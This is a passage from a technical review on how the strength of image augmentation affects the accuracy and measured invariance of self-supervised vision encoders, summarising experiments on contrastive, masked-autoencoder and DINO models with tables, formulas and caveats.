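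Cheng and colleagues suggest that retinal photographs resemble each other so closely that strong cropping makes two views of one eye differ about as much as views of two different eyes. It's also possible that small crops often miss the signs of disease. The study tested only two strengths, so an even weaker setting might have been better still.

*Stronger is not better* (Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo, 2025) reports a similar result for outlining polyps in 1,000 medical images. Replacing SimCLR's crops, colour changes and blur with resizing, rotation and flips raised the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0.693 to 0.726 with batches of 8 images, and from 0.756 to 0.776 with batches of 32. With batches of 64 and a network already trained on ImageNet, the two sets of augmentations gave nearly equal overlap, at 0.819 and 0.820. The comparison changes the type of augmentation as well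 as its strength. Part of the difference may also come from a poor training setup, since a batch of 8 gives only 14 negatives.

### Reconstruction: masking and augmentation

A masked autoencoder is a reconstruction method that divides an image into patches, hides most of them, and passes the rest to an encoder. A second network, the decoder, then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches. The loss is

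$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where M is the set of hidden patches, x_i holds the true pixel values of patch i, rescaled within the patch, and x̂_i is the prediction.

The reconstruction loss does not compare two views of an image. If augmentation turns a red bus green, the model must reconstruct a green bus, and an encoder that discarded colour would make the reconstruction worse. Augmentation therefore varies the training images without directly rewarding invariance.

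The masked fraction acts as a separate strength setting, usually 75%, which leaves 49 of the 196 patches in a standard image visible. If it is too low, the decoder can fill small gaps by continuing nearby textures, and if it is too high, too little of the image may remain to work out what was masked.

*Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) changes the standard method so that it does encourage invariance. The new method creates two views of an image by augmenting and masking it in two different ways. For each view, the encoder produces a summary vector and vectors for the visible patches. In Full-Swingers, the decoder reconstructs each view from that view's visible patches and the other view's summary, so the summary is most useful if it describes what the two views share. In Half-Swingers, the decoder uses one view's summary to reconstruct both views.

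They compared these methods with a standard masked autoencoder at three augmentation strengths. Weak, medium and strong augmentation applied one, two and four RandAugment operations to each view, with magnitudes of 5, 9 and 15. All three settings also included flips and crops from 8–100% of the image, so even "weak" was not especially mild. These are linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet, using the summary vector and ordinary random masks:

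| Epochs | Standard: weak | Medium | Strong | Half-Swingers: weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.9% | 49.2% | 42.6% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 49.1% |
| 200 | 56.8% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 55.1% |
| 800 | 60.7% | 58.1% | 54.9% | 52.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The standard autoencoder mostly did worse as augmentation became stronger. The 24.9% result is probably an outlier, since the same setting with two other masking patterns gave 49.7% and 56.6%. For Half-Swingers, weak augmentation was best after 100 epochs and medium was best after 200 and 800. Strong augmentation started well behind but came within 1.6 points of medium in the longest run, while weak augmentation got worse. Chou's supervised networks showed a similar shift towards stronger augmentation with longer training, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on labels.

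The same peak is sharper in nearest-neighbour accuracy. After 800 epochs, Half-Swingers scored 33.1% with weak augmentation, 56.1% with medium and 54.1% with strong. But when the masking pattern hid patches in small clusters, accuracy rose with each increase in strength, from 38.3% to 41.3% to 47.7%. Averaged over all nine combinations of augmentation and masking pattern, Half-Swingers beat the standard autoencoder by only 0.5 points after 800 epochs, so its overall advantage was less reliable than its best results suggest.

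The same encoders gave the opposite result when recognising handwritten characters from one example each. The 800-epoch Half-Swingers models scored 85.8%, 77.3% and 64.5% with weak, medium and strong augmentation. Fine-tuning hid most of the differences between encoders. The encoder trained with weak augmentation scored 33.1% on ImageNet by nearest neighbour but 82.7% after fine-tuning, slightly ahead of the medium (82.3%) and strong (82.0%) ones. The retinal and polyp results also came from fine-tuned models, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

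To test whether the two views had to differ in their augmentation, Fuller and colleagues gave both the same augmentation, so that only their masks differed. Half-Swingers' nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 50.3% to 12.1%. The training images were nearly as varied as before, so most of the benefit must have come from the differences between views. Fuller and colleagues also used the InfoNCE loss to measure how well the summary vectors could match two augmented copies of an image among 50,000 images. The loss averaged 7.1 for Half-Swingers and 10.4 for the standard autoencoder, compared with 10.8 if every image had the same vector. This loss also depends on how well the vectors separate different images, so it doesn't measure invariance alone.

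Both new methods were tested with masked fractions from 55% to 85%. Half-Swingers did best or nearly best at the usual 75% on most tasks. Full-Swingers did better at 65%, except on handwritten characters, where accuracy dropped from 83% to 73%. Stronger augmentation made Full-Swingers less sensitive to the masked fraction, so the two settings can't be tuned entirely separately.

### An analogy from a vision-language model

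Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide a looser comparison in *Self-Supervised Visual On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, so their scores measure the accuracy of its answers, not the quality of an embedding. One copy of the model, the student, answers a question about a degraded image. A slowly updated copy, the teacher, processes the original image, and training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike most joint-embedding training, this method alters only one of the two images.

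The model averaged 70.58% on six benchmarks before this training. Afterwards it scored:

| Change to the student's image | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution | 75.25% | 75.65% | 75.05% |
| Blur | 74.20% | 75.71% | 75.07% |
| Dropping parts of the encoded image | 72.55% | 73.96% | 73.72% |
| Cropping | 71.53% | 68.76% | 67.44% |

The first three rows all peak at the middle setting, but the differences are very small. For resolution, the middle setting beat the weak one by 0.4 points and the strong one by 0.6. Changing how quickly the teacher was updated moved the average by 0.8 points with no clear trend, so the resolution peak could easily be noise. The three resolution settings also overlapped, shrinking images to 40–70%, 30–60% and 25–50% of their original size. The gains of about 1.5 points from weak to middle blur and token dropping are more convincing than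 the small falls from middle to strong.

Cropping is the exception. Accuracy fell 4.1 points from the weakest setting to the strongest, which Li and colleagues attribute to crops that remove what the question is about. The size of the disruption alone can't explain the lower accuracy with cropping. The mildest crops made the student's and teacher's outputs differ about as much as the best resolution and blur settings did, yet accuracy was about four points lower.

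## Measuring the invariance a network has learned

Accuracy shows whether stronger augmentation made embeddings more useful, but not whether it made them more invariant. SimCLR's colour sweep, for example, did not establish whether the encoder had become less sensitive to colour. To measure invariance directly, researchers either compare an image's embedding before and after a change, or train a classifier to detect the change from the embedding. The two methods can give very different results for the same encoder.

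### Comparing embeddings before and after a change

The simplest invariance score takes a set of test images and a transformation t, such as turning an image grey. It is the average cosine similarity between each image's embedding and that of its altered copy:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\frac{f(x)^\top f(t(x))}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(t(x))\rVert}\right]$$

A score of 1 means the transformation never changes the embedding's direction. However, a collapsed network also scores 1, so the score needs a baseline, such as the average similarity between unrelated images.

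Suppose encoder A gives an image and its altered copy a similarity of 0.95 and two unrelated images 0.90, while encoder B gives 0.80 and 0.10. A has the higher raw score for altered copies, but altering an image lowers the similarity from 1 by 0.05, half the 0.10 drop from replacing it with a different image. For B the drops are 0.20 and 0.90, a ratio of less than a quarter, so B is more invariant relative to how well it separates images.

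Real encoders can resemble A. In *λ-JEPA*, Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) examined VICReg, LeJEPA and a related method, VISReg. The encoders gave very similar embeddings to two views of one image, but also to different images.

An untrained network provides another useful baseline. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained MoCo v2 on ImageNet with spatial augmentations only (crops and flips), appearance augmentations only (colour jitter, greyscale and blur), or both. They then applied 18 transformations to 1,000 test images. These are some of the cosine similarities:

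| Test transformation | Untrained | Spatial only | Appearance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Resized crop | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The untrained network had a greyscale score of 0.81 with random weights, so a score that high is not by itself evidence of learned invariance. Training with crops and flips alone lowered the score to 0.65, which means the encoder became more sensitive to colour. This fits the SimCLR paper's suggestion that a network can match crops by their colours. Adding the appearance augmentations raised the score to 0.96, so they made the encoder less sensitive to colour.

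They also lowered the rotation score from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding a new kind of augmentation makes the recipe stronger, but it can make the encoder less invariant to another transformation. None of these networks was trained on rotated images, so the 0.70 also shows that invariance learned from crops and flips can extend to other spatial changes.

The learned invariance also extended partly to real changes. For photographs of the same object from different viewpoints, similarity was 0.88 after training with spatial augmentations, 0.77 with both kinds and 0.64 with appearance augmentations.

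The choice of measure can change which network appears more invariant. On photographs with real blur, the untrained network appeared slightly more invariant by cosine similarity, scoring 0.91 compared with 0.90 for the network trained with both kinds of augmentation. Ericsson and Gouk also used Mahalanobis distance, which scales each difference by how much embeddings normally vary in that direction. By this measure the trained network was more invariant, with a distance of 19.2 compared with 22.4 for the untrained network.

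The test transformations also matter. In *Exploring Data Augmentations on Self-/Semi-/Fully- Supervised Pre-trained Models* (Mo, Sun and Li, 2023), adding random erasing, which removes parts of images, to MoCo v2 lowered its invariance score from 0.72 to 0.59. Adding CutMix instead, which pastes in part of another image, lowered the score to 0.61, and adding MixUp, which blends two images, lowered it to 0.69.

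This result probably doesn't show that stronger augmentation reduces invariance. The test views seem to have come from each model's own augmentations, so models trained on harder views were also tested on harder views. When Mo and colleagues added labels to the training without changing the augmentations, the score stayed at 0.72 while accuracy rose from 81.7% to 84.9%. The score therefore seems to depend much more on the views than on the encoder. A fair comparison has to use the same test transformations for every encoder.

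Those transformations may also need to be varied. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) separates the part of an embedding that stays constant across augmented copies of an image from the part that changes. Its results for image-generating models were similar across several rich sets of test augmentations, but less stable with random crops alone.

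### Training a classifier to detect the change

A transformation probe tests whether an embedding contains information about a transformation. For rotation, a researcher turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, computes the embeddings with a frozen encoder, and trains a classifier to predict the angle. High accuracy on new images means the embedding still contains information about the angle, but accuracy near chance means only that this classifier couldn't recover it.

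*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* reports four of these probes. The classifiers were small neural networks. The encoder and projector outputs both had 2,048 dimensions, so a difference in size can't explain the results. For the last three rows, the SimCLR team added the transformation to the training augmentations.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Encoder output | Projector output |
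|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Rotation | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Guessing scores 80% in the first row because SimCLR leaves 80% of views in colour. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%, the encoder scored 57% for rotation and 99% for noise, while the projector scored 1% and 19%. The projector still scored 87% for greyscale, so even its output was not invariant to every training augmentation.

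Cosine similarity measures how far an embedding moves, while a probe tests whether it moves in a recognisable way. For example, suppose an embedding of length 1 gains one extra coordinate, equal to 0.1 for original images and −0.1 for noisy ones. If noise changes nothing else, the similarity between an image and its noisy copy is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. The embedding is almost invariant by that score, but a linear probe could detect the noise every time from the sign of the extra coordinate.

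Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*. They trained SimSiam with and without AugSelf, an extra task of predicting how the augmentations of two views differ. The cosine similarity between augmented and original images was 0.926 without AugSelf and 0.925 with it. They then reordered the red, green and blue channels of test images and trained a linear probe to identify which of the six possible orders they had used. The probe's accuracy was 24.7% without AugSelf and 60.5% with it, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

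The similarity was measured on the projector's output, and the probe accuracy on the encoder's. Two encoders can therefore have almost the same similarity after the projector and still differ greatly in how much colour information they contain.

### Does measured invariance rise with strength?

Lee and colleagues also tested this directly for colour. They trained SimSiam with a ResNet-18 on STL-10 several times, multiplying the default colour jitter strength by a different factor each time. Their default matches s = 0.5 on SimCLR's scale, so a factor of 2 would match SimCLR's default.

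For each encoder, they estimated how much information the embedding shared with the image's colour histogram, a count of how often different colour values occur. The estimate uses the InfoNCE loss on a different matching task. Given an embedding and the histograms of N images, a model has to pick the histogram of the right image. If its average loss is L, the estimated shared information is

$$\hat{I} = \log N - L$$

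If the embedding contains no colour information, the model can only guess, so L is log N and the estimate is zero. If the embedding contains enough to identify every histogram, L approaches zero and the estimate approaches log N.

The estimate fell as the colour jitter got stronger, so stronger jitter left less colour information in the encoder's output as well as the projector's. Accuracy also fell on the flowers and food datasets, where colour matters.

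This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one training method, one small network and one training dataset, and covers only colour. The estimate is also a lower bound on the information in the embedding, so part of the fall could mean that the colour information became harder to extract. Losing histogram information is not quite the same as becoming invariant to colour jitter.

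Newer experiments have not shown whether invariance keeps rising after accuracy has peaked. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* tracked a score called ARC in its crop and colour sweeps. ARC rose and fell with linear-probe accuracy, so it is useful for choosing augmentations but can't answer this question.

Most other studies compare training with and without an augmentation. They give good evidence that adding colour changes makes embeddings less sensitive to colour, but they can't show whether invariance rises steadily with strength, levels off early or changes only at extreme settings. There is no comparable measurement of the encoder across a range of crop strengths, even though cropping is the augmentation that matters most for accuracy in several experiments.

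### The answer depends on the layer

SimCLR's probes gave very different results before and after the projector, and the gradients that train the encoder help to explain why. For a linear projector with output z = W^⊤h, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the embedding is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = W\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

For a direction v that the projector removes, W^⊤v = 0, so the gradient's component along v is

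$$v^\top W\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = (W^\top v)^\top \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = 0$$

If v encodes rotation, this gradient does nothing to remove that information. The encoder may still hold the information because it is useful for other things. For example, the direction of an edge helps to identify a shape but also changes when the image rotates.

When the SimCLR team trained with a linear projector, its matrix had only a few large eigenvalues, so it strongly shrank most directions of the embedding. Their usual non-linear projector can remove information in more complicated ways. Embeddings trained with it were about 3 points more accurate on ImageNet than those trained with a linear projector, and over 10 points more accurate than those trained without one.

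Layers within the encoder also differ. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) examined every layer of several large vision transformers, including DINO's successors DINOv2, trained on about 142 million images, and DINOv3, trained on about 1.7 billion. Each test pair showed either one object from two viewpoints or an object and its mirror image. A small classifier predicted which kind of pair it was from the two images' embeddings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

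Flipping a picture of an object horizontally gives a picture of its mirror image, so an embedding fully invariant to flips would make it nearly impossible to tell an object from its mirror image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both train with horizontal flips, yet their middle layers gave good accuracy on this task, both for simple block figures and for realistic scenes of fruit on a table. Accuracy dropped towards the last layers of most models, but much less in DINOv3. When the block figures could rotate freely, only the largest DINOv3 model did better than guessing, and only around layers 18 and 19.

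The middle layers also showed signs of equivariance. As a block figure turned through 360 degrees, its embeddings at layer 16 traced a smooth loop that followed the angle, while those at layer 3 showed no such pattern.

DINOv3 was trained on different data from DINOv2 and has an extra loss term, so the comparison doesn't show which change preserved the information. Mason and colleagues also didn't vary augmentation strength. They tested a masked autoencoder too, whose reconstruction loss doesn't directly reward invariance, but a simple classifier couldn't recover an object's orientation from any of its layers. Less pressure towards invariance evidently doesn't guarantee that orientation can be recovered this way.

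*What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2's equivariance with a linear probe that labels the objects in an image. The test alters the image, computes features for each patch, reverses the alteration on the grid of features, and passes the result to the probe. If the features move with the image, the probe should do as well as it does on the unaltered image. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 for unaltered images and 0.760 after shifting the image sideways with wrap-around, but 0.476 after turning it upside down and 0.456 after a quarter turn. The features therefore followed shifts closely but not rotations. They may still contain the rotation in a form this probe cannot use.

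### Separate scores for invariance and equivariance

A low cosine similarity can mean that an embedding changed either predictably or erratically. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) introduces two scores to separate these cases. The method works on a layer's feature map, a grid with many values (channels) at each position.

For a batch of images, it arranges the features in a table with one row for each grid position and one column for each channel of each image. A second table holds the features of the transformed images. After discarding minor directions that account for about 1% of the variation, the method looks for a weighted combination of positions in each table, w₁ and v₁, such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this for further pairs, giving r pairs with correlations ρ₁ to ρ_r. The scores are

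$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i\,\lvert\cos(w_i, v_i)\rvert$$

If shifting a picture moves the response to a cat's ear from one part of the grid to another, the correlation stays high but the weights fall on different positions, so equivariance is high and invariance is low. On simple test features, both scores were near 1 when nothing changed and near 0 for random features. After shifts, rotations and rescaling, equivariance stayed above 0.85 while invariance dropped sharply.

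Lin and colleagues then trained supervised ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-100, with and without small random rotations, shifts and changes in size. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. They conclude that augmentation strengthens both properties and that increasing one need not reduce the other.

The invariance and equivariance scores are not independent. Each term in the invariance score is the correlation ρ multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so better correlations raise both scores. Dividing the invariance score by the equivariance score gives the average alignment of the weights, with stronger correlations counting for more. This average rose only from about 0.62 to 0.66, so most of the measured gain in invariance came from features responding more predictably to the transformations, and little of it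 from features staying in the same place.

In a ResNet-18, equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. A vision transformer had invariance scores of 0.03 to 0.06 across its layers, so a score that is low for one architecture may be normal for another.

These networks were trained on labels. The experiment compared augmentation with no augmentation, so it doesn't show how either score would change with augmentation strength. The method also detects only linear relationships between grid positions, so it suits rotations and shifts better than colour changes.

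### Identical predictions, different invariance

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) proves that an embedding's invariance generally cannot be inferred from the model's outputs, so these measurements are still needed. For example, a classifier may give the same answer for a photograph and its rotated copy even if its embedding is not invariant to rotation.

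Take an encoder h and a classifier c, and append some extra information q(x) to the embedding:

$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u)$$

The new classifier ignores the extra part, so it makes the same prediction as before for every input. But if q records the image's rotation, the new embedding is not invariant to rotation, even if the old one was. The general theorem concerns a fiber, the paper's term for the set of all allowed encoder–classifier pairs that make the same predictions. Predictions determine a property of the embedding exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

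Sevetlidis added information about transformations to the embeddings of trained networks. This raised the accuracy of a transformation probe from 59.5% to 79.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.3% to 70.3% on STL-10, without changing any predictions.

Restrictions on the model can rule out such additions. For example, if the classifier gives a different output for every embedding, an unchanged output implies an unchanged embedding. Ordinary classifiers do not meet this condition, because they assign the same label to thousands of different dogs.

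The theorem covers supervised learning, but its construction also applies to joint-embedding methods, with the projector in place of the classifier. A low training loss therefore doesn't show how invariant the encoder is.

Ordinary training can also produce different embeddings with similar accuracy. Sevetlidis trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, then measured how far augmentation moved their embeddings and how well a probe could identify the background, which was either land or water:

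| Training | Accuracy | Movement under augmentation | Background probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.7% | 0.387 | 88.7% |
| Penalty for movement under augmentation | 89.0% | 0.326 | 89.3% |
| Limit on information in the embedding | 88.8% | 0.444 | 85.5% |

The encoder with the information limit contained less accessible information about the background, but its embeddings moved the most. The movement scores varied by about 0.1 between runs, so their order is uncertain. The lower background score is clearer, and it did not come with a lower movement score. Removing one kind of unwanted information evidently does not always make an embedding more stable under other changes.

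A single invariance score can support only a narrow claim, such as that small rotations change a layer's output less in one network than in another. It can't show that the layer contains no information about rotation, that other layers behave the same way, or that the embedding will be better for a particular task. To show how invariance changes with augmentation strength, researchers would need to train encoders at different strengths, test them all with the same transformations, and apply both similarity scores and probes before and after the projector.

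## How the best invariance depends on the task

Researchers train encoders with different augmentations and test each encoder on several tasks to find out which invariances are useful. They have found that the same augmentation can improve results on one task and make them much worse on another.

### A digit, its position and its background

In 2020, Tian and colleagues built a dataset that let them control exactly what two views had in common. Each video shows a handwritten digit moving across a still photograph and bouncing off the edges. One view was the first ten frames, and the other was a single image based on the twentieth frame. In that image, they kept some of three factors (the digit, its position and the background) and replaced the rest at random. Randomly replacing a factor works like an extremely strong augmentation of it.

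They trained a small network on each combination, froze it, and fitted linear models for three tasks. Random guessing would give about 90% error on the digit and background tasks, which each had ten classes.

| What the views share | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
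| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| Background and digit | 88.2% | 53.9% | 16.3 |
| Background and position | 88.8% | 53.8% | 15.9 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| (Trained on labels) | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

When the views shared only the digit, the error rate for classifying digits was 16.8%. When they shared all three factors, it was 88.8%, hardly better than guessing, even though the views still shared the digit. Tian and colleagues suggest that the network used the background as a shortcut. This seems likely, because a batch of 128 videos has about 13 examples of each digit but few that share a background photograph, so the background is a much more reliable way to match views.

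Varying a factor between views therefore removes most information about it, but keeping a factor the same doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it. Good digit embeddings require varying the background, because the background is easier to match than the digit. Varying it cut digit error from 88.8% to 14.5%, while background error rose from 56.3% to 88.9%. Position stayed hard to recover while the views also shared the digit, and its error fell to 3.95 pixels only when both the background and the digit varied.

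One result fits this pattern less well. When the views shared only position, digit classification error was 57.9%, far lower than guessing would give, probably because finding a digit requires features that also contain some information about its shape.

No combination in the table worked for all three tasks. But the encoder's output had only 64 numbers, so a larger network might have been able to represent more than one factor.

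### Crops and colour changes on real photographs

Ericsson and Gouk's MoCo v2 encoders provide a similar comparison on ordinary photographs. The spatial encoder was trained with crops and flips, the appearance encoder with colour changes and blur, and the default encoder with both. Crops covered at least 20% of the image, and colour jitter matched s = 0.5 on SimCLR's scale.

The invariance the encoders learned partly carried over to real changes in lighting. Across photographs taken at different exposures, similarity was 0.96 for the appearance encoder, 0.90 for the default and 0.69 for the spatial one. When the direction of the light changed, the order reversed, with the spatial encoder at 0.90, the default at 0.84 and the appearance encoder at 0.79. In those photographs a spotlight lit different parts of an object in a dim room, which is perhaps more like cropping than like a change of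 colour.

Another test measured how well embeddings of computer-generated scenes could be used to predict the scenes' properties. For an object's rotation, R² averaged 0.81 with the appearance encoder and 0.65 with the spatial one. For the object's colour, the scores were 0.56 and 0.93, respectively. Each encoder kept some of the information it was trained to ignore.

Ericsson and Gouk then froze the encoders and fitted linear models for six tasks. The first three columns below give classification accuracy. The other three give R² for locating points on faces in two datasets and joints on athletes' bodies in another. A plus sign means they joined the embeddings of separate encoders into one longer vector.

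| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 | Flowers | Faces (300W) | Faces (CelebA) | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Trained on labels | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Spatial | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Default | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
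| Spatial + appearance | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Default + spatial + appearance | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Three default encoders | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| One default encoder, three times wider | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

The default recipe adds crops and flips to the appearance recipe. These additions raised flower accuracy from 0.20 to 0.83 but lowered the 300W face score from 0.68 to 0.47. A crop moves and rescales every point on a face, and a flip swaps left and right, so an encoder that ignores these changes keeps less information about where those points are.

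Adding colour changes to the spatial recipe, however, improved all six scores. Even flower accuracy rose, from 0.74 to 0.83, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiments it fell as colour jitter got stronger. The two results are compatible if some colour change helps remove the colour shortcut and more destroys useful information, but the studies used different methods and training data.

Ericsson and Gouk conclude that tasks involving pose benefit from appearance augmentation alone. The evidence is strong for 300W but weak elsewhere. On CelebA the appearance encoder beat the default by only 0.02, and on body pose the default encoder did better. Published encoders from BYOL, SwAV, Barlow Twins and DINO all did worse in their tests than the default MoCo v2 on the face and pose tasks. They suspect that researchers have tuned the usual augmentations too closely to object recognition.

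Joining all three embeddings gave the best average across the six tasks, 0.71 compared with 0.67 for the default encoder alone. Some of this gain came from using three networks, since three default encoders averaged 0.69. Combining different invariances helped most clearly on 300W, where the mixed set scored 0.65 and the three default encoders scored 0.52, although the appearance encoder alone did slightly better than the mixed set on that task.

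Stronger augmentation does not necessarily make an encoder worse at locating objects. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned encoders for object detection on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Their strongest augmentation recipe reached an average precision of 57.6, compared with 57.0 for MoCo v2 after equally long pretraining. However, fine-tuning may have restored some information about position.

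### What cropping teaches, and on which images

In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) asked why matching crops works. They compared a network trained on labels with MoCo v2 and PIRL, a contrastive method that also cuts crops into pieces. Their invariance score, from 0 to 100, measures how consistently the ten most reliable units for each category respond as the images change.

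| What changes between images | Trained on labels | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the object is hidden | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Which example of the category | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive encoders scored higher only for partly hidden objects. This makes sense because a crop removes part of an object from view, much as another object in front of it would. But no crop shows the back of a chair, and the contrastive loss pushes different photographs apart even if both show chairs.

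The viewpoint result depends on the measure used. Ericsson and Gouk used photographs from the same collection of objects on a turntable and found the opposite order, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 for MoCo v2 and 0.64 for the network trained on labels. They compared whole embeddings, while Purushwalkam and Gupta selected the best units for each category and scored them partly on how well they tell categories apart. Cropping therefore probably teaches some invariance to viewpoint, but in a form less useful for recognising objects than what labels teach.

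Matching crops also assumes that both crops show the same thing. ImageNet photographs usually have one object near the centre. But in a photograph of a living room, one crop may show a sofa and the other a fridge, and training still pulls their embeddings together.

Purushwalkam and Gupta tested this by training one MoCo v2 encoder on 118,000 cluttered scenes from the COCO dataset and another on 118,000 single objects cut out of COCO. On whole Pascal photographs, the encoder trained on scenes had the higher mean average precision, 64.4 compared with 59.6. On single objects cut out of Pascal photographs, the encoder trained on objects scored higher, 75.3 compared with 71.9. Sofas and televisions often appear together, so confusing them lowers an encoder's score only a little when the task is just to list what is in a room.

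The object-trained encoder also won on whole photographs that contained either a table or a chair but not both, though only by 74.9 to 73.6. This test checked whether its earlier win came from test images that looked like its training images. Cluttered training images do seem to make cropping less effective, but only by a few points.

Video contains real changes of viewpoint. When Purushwalkam and Gupta took positive pairs from frames at least 40 apart, the viewpoint score rose from 81.6 to 83.9, but linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 30.3% to 29.3%. When they also matched regions tracked through the video, the viewpoint score reached 85.0 and accuracy rose to 36.5%. More invariance to viewpoint was evidently not enough by itself to improve accuracy. The tracking may have helped mainly because both views then showed the same object.

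### Different classes in the same dataset

Average accuracy over classes can hide these conflicts. In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 encoders while varying crop size, hue, and how often they applied colour jitter and flips. Overall accuracy changed little, but accuracy on individual classes changed a lot, sometimes in opposite directions. With VICReg, small crops raised accuracy on caterpillars and lowered it on crocodiles. Bendidi and colleagues suggest that small crops emphasise texture, which identifies a caterpillar well.

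It is less certain how common such conflicts are. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the researchers counted the classes whose accuracy was negatively correlated with that of at least one other class (correlation below −0.3, p < 0.05). The proportion was higher on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to classes that overlap when colours change, but each CIFAR-100 class also has 99 possible partners instead of nine, so chance matches are more likely. The repeated runs behind individual examples are better evidence than this count.

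Bendidi and colleagues found larger effects when they changed the kind of augmentation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, training with padding, colour inversion, rotation and crops gave 99.6% accuracy in classifying the digits. Training with vertical flips, rotation, crops and random erasing gave 62.1%. The second set of augmentations still produced embeddings with fairly distinct clusters, but they grouped images by line thickness and writing style. An encoder that classifies digits poorly could therefore be a reasonable starting point for comparing handwriting, although the researchers did not test that task directly.

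Their microscopy experiment shows why the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. They trained MoCo v2 on images of single cells, some treated with a drug, and sorted the embeddings into two clusters without using labels. The scores below measure how well the clusters matched treated and untreated cells, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Both recipes also included colour jitter and affine transformations, such as shifts and stretches.

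| Drug | With mild crops | With strong rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Nocodazole | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Cytochalasin B | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Taxol | 0.16 | 0.38 |

A cell on a slide has no fixed orientation, so even a large rotation removes no information about the drug's effects. But even a mild crop can cut off the edge of the cell, where some of those effects are visible.

The best augmentations for a set of images can also depend on how the embeddings will be used. Johnson, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification*, trained SimCLR on 5,824 photographs of the night sky. Adding colour distortion made a classifier of aurora types somewhat more accurate but made the embeddings worse for clustering, which the team wanted to use to find new types. They give no figures for the effect of colour distortion. They left colour distortion out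 and still reached 90.9% accuracy. They also flipped images only from top to bottom, because swapping left and right would have taught the encoder to ignore where in the sky an aurora appeared.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these encoders are small by current standards. A much larger encoder might keep all the information that any task needs, and then the choice of augmentation would matter less.

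The training loss gives one reason to doubt this. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) analyses DINO, which compares the outputs for two views as probability distributions, q and p. Once the student and teacher networks agree, the loss for a pair is the cross-entropy, which satisfies

$$\mathrm{CE}(q, p) \geq H(q)$$

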